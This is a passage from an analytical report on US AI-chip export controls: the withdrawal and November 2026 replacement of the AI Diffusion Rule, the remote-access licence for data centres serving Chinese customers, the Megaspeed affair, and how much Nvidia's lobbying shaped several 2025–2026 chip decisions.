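- For 200,000 chips or more, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March, officials were considering requiring foreign countries to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

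These quantities were large by the standards of the Biden rule. A GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s, so the lowest tier went up to about 3,800 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the small-order exception had allowed a buyer in a year. In the middle tier, 100,000 GB300s would equal 380,000 H100s, more than a national validated end user (VEU) could have held in one country in 2027.

The draft dropped the Biden rule's country tiers and caps, and Freifeld wrote for Reuters that it departed markedly from Biden's approach. But it took its worldwide licence requirement and assurances between governments from the Biden rule, and it would have been stricter than that rule on buyers in Germany or Japan. Commerce insisted on 5 March that it would not return to the "burdensome" Biden rule, and said officials were discussing how to formalise the approach they had used for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

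Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) noted that the White House website gave no reason. An official told Reuters that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. In August, Tom's Hardware attributed the withdrawal to pushback from the American AI industry but did not name the companies.

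Both explanations are plausible, since the same disagreement had divided Trump's officials over the Gulf deals. Non-enforcement had also made delay easier, because the approaching compliance date that forced a decision in May 2025 was no longer a deadline. Officials could already negotiate large sales to the Gulf one licence at a time, without writing down terms that every other country could ask for.

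### Did dropping the rule open a gap?

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever that company is located. The chips include Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

BIS had introduced the same requirement in 2023, but it probably needed confirming because the AI Diffusion Rule had since replaced the older licence requirements with a worldwide one. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 regulation as restoring the earlier requirements for particular groups of countries, which implies that they had been removed. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could therefore have argued that the 2023 requirement no longer existed and that BIS had promised not to enforce its replacement.

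Tech Times wrote that an "18-month enforcement gap" may have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without licences. It also reported that Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap. Eighteen months is too long, since the guidance came less than 17 months after the rule's publication and less than 13 months after the May 2025 announcement.

The officials seem to have the better argument about what exporters should have understood. In May 2025, Steptoe was already telling clients that the end of the AI Diffusion Rule did not affect the older chip controls. Anyone who sold Blackwells to a Chinese subsidiary on the assumption that it did was taking a big risk. But BIS could have avoided the argument by restoring the old text in 2025, without having to agree on a replacement.

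A better argument is that dropping the rule left older gaps open. *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, accepted that the rule would have been too rigid for allies but predicted that China would use existing weaknesses in the controls. Malaysian companies could still buy any number of chips and rent them to Chinese customers. The rule would have limited the purchases and put conditions on some of the rentals.

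### Why renting chips was legal

The export controls had not covered renting out computing power because of how BIS defined an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014. A company that could not ship an H100 to Shanghai could therefore let a customer there use one in Johor.

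Some members of Congress wanted to change this by law. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House later passed a revised version over objections from industry groups and foreign governments worried about giving Washington such broad power over an international service.

By August 2026 the administration was considering acting without Congress. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Commerce might show trade groups a rule on remote access as early as September. The article also noted doubts about Commerce's authority to issue one.

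### Megaspeed, Huang's resignation and the quarrel over Commerce

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. His resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Megaspeed was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would violate US export controls. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) says it was also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, which would generally have been legal at the time. The Associated Press reported as fact that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, but described the diversion only as a suspicion.

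Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations". The case concerned servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia said it was looking into whether companies had re-exported chips from its territory. Neither statement is a finding that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and Huang's resignation does not establish that he or Nvidia broke the law.

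The affair also set two members of Trump's cabinet against each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict exports of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed, which put pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Trump acknowledged the tension on 16 November and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said. He was leaving that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

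BIS released the new regulation the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments normally comment on each other's regulations, but it is strange for an agency to announce that others wrote its regulation. BIS may have wanted to share the credit, but it seems more likely that it wanted to make clear to industry and to China whose idea the regulation was, because the Treasury Secretary had publicly criticised Commerce during the preceding week.

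In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the regulation the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal may explain when the regulation was written and by whom, but not all of its contents, because Commerce had drafted controls on Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025 and was working on remote access by August 2026. Morrison Foerster found some of the changes predictable and others unexpected.

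### What the November regulation removed and kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and states that the rule "has never been enforced". The new regulation took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it as document 2026-23529 (91 FR 74970). It refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order, but it covers the same chips.

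BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, so the country caps no longer have any effect. It also deleted several licence exceptions and code 4E091, the control on model weights. An American developer can now send the weights of a closed model to a company in India or Poland without the licence that the 2025 rule would have required under that code.

Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the exception for companies that make chips and servers, which has become more useful in Malaysia because the country has such factories and now needs licences for its chips. The other is the worldwide reach over chips made abroad with American technology. BIS needed that reach for its new control on data centres, which applies worldwide.

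### The licence for data centres with Chinese customers

BIS regulates the delivery of chips according to what the seller knows about their future use, and still does not treat renting out computing power as an export in itself. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS will decide applications case by case, without the AI Diffusion Rule's presumption of denial for such countries.

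12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This is a low threshold. It equals about 200 GB300s, or just under three of Nvidia's 72-chip systems.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents, approx. |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 threshold for service to Chinese and similar customers | 12,000,000 | 760 |
| 2025 small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| 2025 country cap, for three years | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |

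The new threshold is less than half the old small-order limit and about 1.5 per cent of the country cap, but it applies only to computing power for customers from embargoed countries. The 2025 limits applied to the chips that a buyer or country could receive, whoever used them. A Polish data centre could therefore install a million H100s without reaching the new threshold if all its customers were European.

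At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese developer could try to rent 700 H100s at each of 70 data centres, but BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads over a network. Training one model across 70 sites would almost certainly link them, though running copies of a finished model at separate sites might not.

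The control also still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later signs up a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS also removed the usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, so putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement.

Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat is more effective against companies that want Nvidia's next generation of chips than against those content with what they have. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", and companies that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to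 challenge those assertions.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it did not see the same security threat in them. This could matter a lot to ByteDance, which needs computing power to recommend videos on TikTok but also develops AI models. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia might have to establish whether its chips were being used for recommendations or for AI development, and the same chips can do both.

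### Licences for five more countries

The regulation also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The older requirements for China, the Gulf states and other listed countries continue. Exports to Poland, India and Switzerland, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped, need no licence unless the chips are for a restricted buyer or use.

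The five-country requirement does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. Microsoft can therefore receive chips for a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one. In this respect the regulation favours American cloud companies more than Biden's rule did, because the exclusion has no equivalent of that rule's 7 per cent limit per country. The exclusion does not cover remote access, so Microsoft would still need a licence to provide Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP from those chips.

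| Situation | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company buying for Poland | 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, then the country cap or VEU status | No licence |
| Malaysian company buying for Malaysia | The same as in Poland | Licence |
| American company buying for Malaysia | Up to 7 per cent of its chips with universal VEU status | No licence, but the exporter must report |
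| Large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Restrictions mainly on training frontier models | Licence above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems |
| Export of advanced closed model weights | Licence, with exceptions | No licence under code 4E091 |

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the regulation in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

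Smugglers can still move to countries that the new regulation does not cover. Carnegie had expected them to turn to India or Latin America, and the regulation covers Brazil but not India. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Smugglers who set up in a new country will still have some time before the licence requirement applies there, but perhaps less than the years they had in Malaysia.

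## Where Nvidia won and lost on other chip rules

Nvidia wanted the AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn, but so did Republican senators, European officials, big cloud companies and two Gulf governments. The withdrawal alone therefore doesn't show how much influence Nvidia had. Nvidia also fought several other chip rules in 2025, usually with fewer allies, and its record on those gives some idea of what it could achieve by itself.

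### Which cases are worth comparing

A win is weak evidence of influence if the government would probably have done the same anyway. Suppose officials would drop a rule 80 per cent of the time without effective pressure from Nvidia, and 95 per cent of the time with it. If they drop the rule, the odds that the pressure was effective rise by a factor of only about 1.2 (95 ÷ 80).

Now suppose officials dislike what Nvidia is asking for. They would agree 10 per cent of the time without effective pressure and 50 per cent of the time with it. If Nvidia wins, the odds that its pressure works rise fivefold, and if it loses, they fall by almost half. These percentages are invented, but they show why the best test cases are those in which Nvidia stood nearly alone or officials leaned against it.

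Disputes over sales to China come closest, because Nvidia's allies against the AI Diffusion Rule mostly did not support it in those disputes. Even Oracle and the seven Republican senators who wanted the rule withdrawn accepted controls on China.

### The H20 licence requirement, April 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the US limits on processing power, and it wanted to keep selling the chip in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed one. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the speeds at which a chip reads its memory and exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia had kept those speeds high when it cut the processing power, so the requirement closed the gap in the rules that it had designed the H20 to fit. Officials said the chips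 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

TrendForce noted that the Commerce Department also imposed the requirement on AMD's MI308 chip. There was pressure for the restriction from outside the chip industry. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, quotes a policy group that thought DeepSeek's supercomputer had probably already breached US rules.

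Huang had tried in person to prevent the restriction, attending a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Trump reportedly suspends Nvidia H20 export ban plan after $1 million dinner* relayed an NPR report that officials had spent months preparing the ban. They reportedly suspended the plan after the dinner, but the reprieve lasted only days, as Data Center Dynamics noted. On 14 April, Nvidia announced that it and its partners planned to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. The same day, the government told the company that the H20 requirement would last indefinitely.

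Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. It recorded $4.5 billion, for unsold chips and supplies it had promised to buy, according to Nvidia (2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction, about a tenth of its revenue for the period.

The H20 requirement is the most useful comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule because it came only a month earlier. Nvidia lost even though it was lobbying the same administration and Huang had just dined at the president's club. The main differences were that the chips were going to China and that Nvidia had few allies. In May, Steptoe cited the H20 requirement as a clear signal that the administration would keep strong export controls whatever it did about the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials may have found it easier to please Nvidia in May because they had just hurt it in April, but that is speculation.

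### The H20 reversal, July and August 2025

Nvidia wanted permission to sell the H20 in China again, and AMD wanted the same for its MI308. Huang campaigned for months and finished with a private pitch to Trump that stressed American jobs, according to Finance Magnates' *How Jensen Huang Got Trump to Greenlight AI Chips for China*, a summary of reporting by Tripp Mickle of the New York Times. Huang met Trump at the White House in July. Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration agreed to allow the sales that month, three months after stopping them.

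The permission came at a price. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD had to pay a share too. If Nvidia's sales had returned to the level of early 2025, its payment would have been:

15% × $4.6 billion = $690 million a quarter

Nvidia would still have kept about $3.9 billion a quarter that it could not otherwise have earned, so this was a good deal for the company.

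It is also much better evidence of Nvidia's influence than the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials had prepared the restriction for months and justified it on security grounds, and it is hard to see what had changed about Chinese supercomputers by July. But the United States and China were negotiating over trade that summer, and chips were something American officials could offer. The payment also gave the government its own reason to agree, and Nvidia would presumably not have given up 15 per cent of its sales if it could have dictated the policy.

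### The GAIN AI Act, December 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have required American chipmakers to serve buyers in the United States before selling advanced AI chips abroad. Its supporters wanted to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, but Nvidia opposed this.

AMD would have faced the same requirement. Nvidia's American customers had less reason to object, because cloud companies and AI developers would have had priority in buying chips. So Nvidia couldn't count on the support Microsoft and Oracle had given it against the country caps.

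Huang argued against the act in a meeting with Trump in early December, and lawmakers removed it from the defence bill soon afterwards, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Huang told reporters that the act was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI Diffusion Rule. He also said he supported export controls in general.

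The order of events is weaker evidence of Nvidia's influence than it seems. When Huang spoke to reporters after the meeting, he was already praising lawmakers for backing away from the act, so they may have started backing away before he saw the president. Trump's officials had also been promoting chip exports since May and had their own reasons to dislike a law that put foreign customers last.

### The H200 decision, December 2025 to January 2026

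Nvidia's biggest win was being allowed to apply to sell the H200 in China with a realistic chance of approval. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, a TPP of about 15,800, and more memory. The H20's TPP is about 2,400. Within eight months, the administration went from blocking the H20 to approving a chip with nearly seven times its processing power.

Trump approved the sales on 8 December 2025 in return for 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into the regulations on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny such applications. It now promised to review them case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the exporter certified, among other things, that:

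- exports would not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity needed for their chips
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would be at most half of what it had shipped for use in the United States
- the buyer would screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access
- an independent American laboratory would check the chips' performance before they left the country.

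The volume limit was generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to send 500,000 to China. The AI Diffusion Rule had set Poland's basic cap at the equivalent of 50,000 H100s over three years.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. It would therefore consider an H200 shipment to a data centre in Shanghai on its merits but would expect to refuse the same shipment to a Chinese company's data centre in Johor. This is hard to explain as security policy, and makes more sense if officials started from a deal to sell chips to China and changed as little else as possible.

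AMD benefited too. Its MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's advertised speeds, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit AMD's chip rather than Nvidia's. But the evidence that Nvidia led the effort is unusually direct. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told a House committee under oath in December 2026 that Huang had driven the push to sell H200s in China, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), a newsletter article based on the transcript.

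Teter also said that a senior Commerce official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. He sent a draft to prospective Chinese buyers and included their edits in a proposal to Washington. Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had gone.

Nothing similar is publicly known about the AI Diffusion Rule. Two weeks before the administration dropped it, Huang told reporters that he did not know what the new version would be.

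Officials' preferences are harder to judge in this case. Since 2022, the United States had by default denied licenses to export chips of this class to China. But by December 2025, White House officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei's best system matched a comparable one from Nvidia. If they believed this, they had their own reason to approve the H200, though Huang had been making the same argument to them all year.

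The timing of two transactions has attracted suspicion. YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026) reports that Nvidia committed $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom in October 2025, between the H20 reversal and the H200 approval. Trump's accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares on 6 January 2026, about a week before the H200 rule came out. Nvidia said the donation was unrelated to its business interests, and Trump's representatives said independent managers had bought the shares. YAC News is a little-known outlet, but it is careful to say that the documents do not establish any agreement linking the money to the approvals. Both transactions came too late to explain the end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

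### The cases side by side

The November 2026 regulation came four days after Huang resigned (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). The result was mixed for Nvidia. BIS removed the global caps, which the investment writer Gayed (2026) celebrated as a major deregulation in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, but it added licence requirements for five countries and for data centres with large Chinese customers.

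| Decision | What Nvidia wanted | Who else wanted it | Officials' apparent preference beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | No requirement | AMD | Against Nvidia | Loss |
| AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Withdrawal | Most of the industry, Republican senators, the EU, Gulf states | Divided, but for major changes | Win |
| H20 reversal, July–August 2025 | Sales to China | AMD | Against Nvidia in April, unclear by July | Win, for 15 per cent of revenue |
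| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Removal from the defence bill | AMD had the same interest | Probably with Nvidia | Win |
| H200 sales, December 2025–January 2026 | Sales to China | AMD | Unclear, after years of presumed denial | Win, for 25 per cent and other conditions |
| New regulation, November 2026 | No caps or new licences | Cloud companies, on the caps | Against remote access by China | Mixed |

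Nvidia did much better after May 2025 than before. In April it lost the fight over the H20 restriction, in which only AMD was clearly on its side. By the end of the year it was winning similar fights, though it had to pay for both China approvals. If the April loss is a fair guide to Nvidia's strength that spring, the company probably could not have got rid of the AI Diffusion Rule alone. The H200 decision suggests a much more powerful company, but it came seven months after the rule's withdrawal.

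### What others have said about the May 2025 decision

The Verge gave Nvidia the most credit, in an article headlined *Nvidia's flattery of Trump wins reversal of AI chip limits*. Its evidence includes Nvidia's January statement and dominant market share, which the rule put at risk. It also published a photograph of Huang at the Saudi royal court on 13 May, the day of the announcement. This is good evidence that Nvidia had a motive, tried to please Trump and could get near him, but not that the flattery worked. The same argument would apply almost as well to the H20 restriction, which Nvidia failed to stop.

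Axios was more cautious, calling the decision a win for chipmakers like Nvidia, which only describes who benefited. It also reported that the rule had been a top target for the Trump administration as well as for AI and chip companies.

Two other assessments rely on the similarity between the government's reasons and the critics' complaints. Kharon, which analyses sanctions and trade risks, wrote that BIS had "aligned with industry criticisms" and named Nvidia as the most notable company to speak out. The law firm Jenner & Block wrote that the administration had "lent support to its critics" but did not single out Nvidia. The government's reasons do resemble the complaints of the critics as a group, but BIS left out Nvidia's main argument, which was about Chinese competition.

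CSET and the Council on Foreign Relations instead emphasized diplomacy and the Gulf deals. Feith saw "good reasons" for not enforcing the rule but did not say whether Nvidia had supplied any of them.

Nvidia's harshest critics have mostly written about China. In the New Republic article *Nvidia's in Bed With a Chinese Spy*, Noah (2026) concluded that "national security is for sale". He wrote it days after Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive became public. American officials suspected the executive of spying for China, though Trump has said he believes Huang did not know of any spying. Former export officials and Democratic lawmakers have also asked whether Nvidia's money and access influenced decisions, but the payments in question came after May 2025. These critics may be right about the H200, but we can learn little from them about the AI Diffusion Rule.

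### How far the comparison can go

There are only a handful of cases, two of them about the same chip, and people could reasonably disagree about how to score them. For example, someone who thinks Trump always intended to trade the H20 back to China would not count its return as a win for Nvidia.

AMD had the same interest as Nvidia in nearly every case, and the two companies worked through some of the same organisations. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Teter helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he had long been on the board, to preserve the industry's ability to sell to China. That is far more than the $940,000 Nvidia itself reported for the first quarter of 2025, although other members shared the association's goals and the two figures may cover very different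 periods. Nvidia's own disclosures therefore understate the lobbying it could influence.

The disclosures also leave out many conversations. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick, several times a day. Teter was not one of the two lobbyists Nvidia named in its report for early 2025. If he was already talking to officials this often that spring, Nvidia may have influenced the May decision more than the public record suggests. But the reporting on him is mainly about China, and nobody has published an account of what he or Huang told officials about the AI Diffusion Rule.

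Nvidia's access also grew quickly, which makes it risky to judge its influence in May 2025 by what it achieved later. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Huang was still saying he "would be delighted" to be invited to Mar-a-Lago. He first met Trump at the end of that month, and dined at the club in April. By December, a meeting between them could plausibly have helped remove a provision from the defence bill. Even after Huang resigned, Trump said a push to bring him back as chief executive "isn't a bad idea".

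Another dispute over chip rules is unresolved. In July 2026 lawmakers added the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns chip exports to China, to the next defence bill. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by September the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften it, while Senator Warren warned that Nvidia's profits could override national security. The companies asked for something similar in 2025 and got it, but at that time Huang could take the case to Trump as Nvidia's chief executive.
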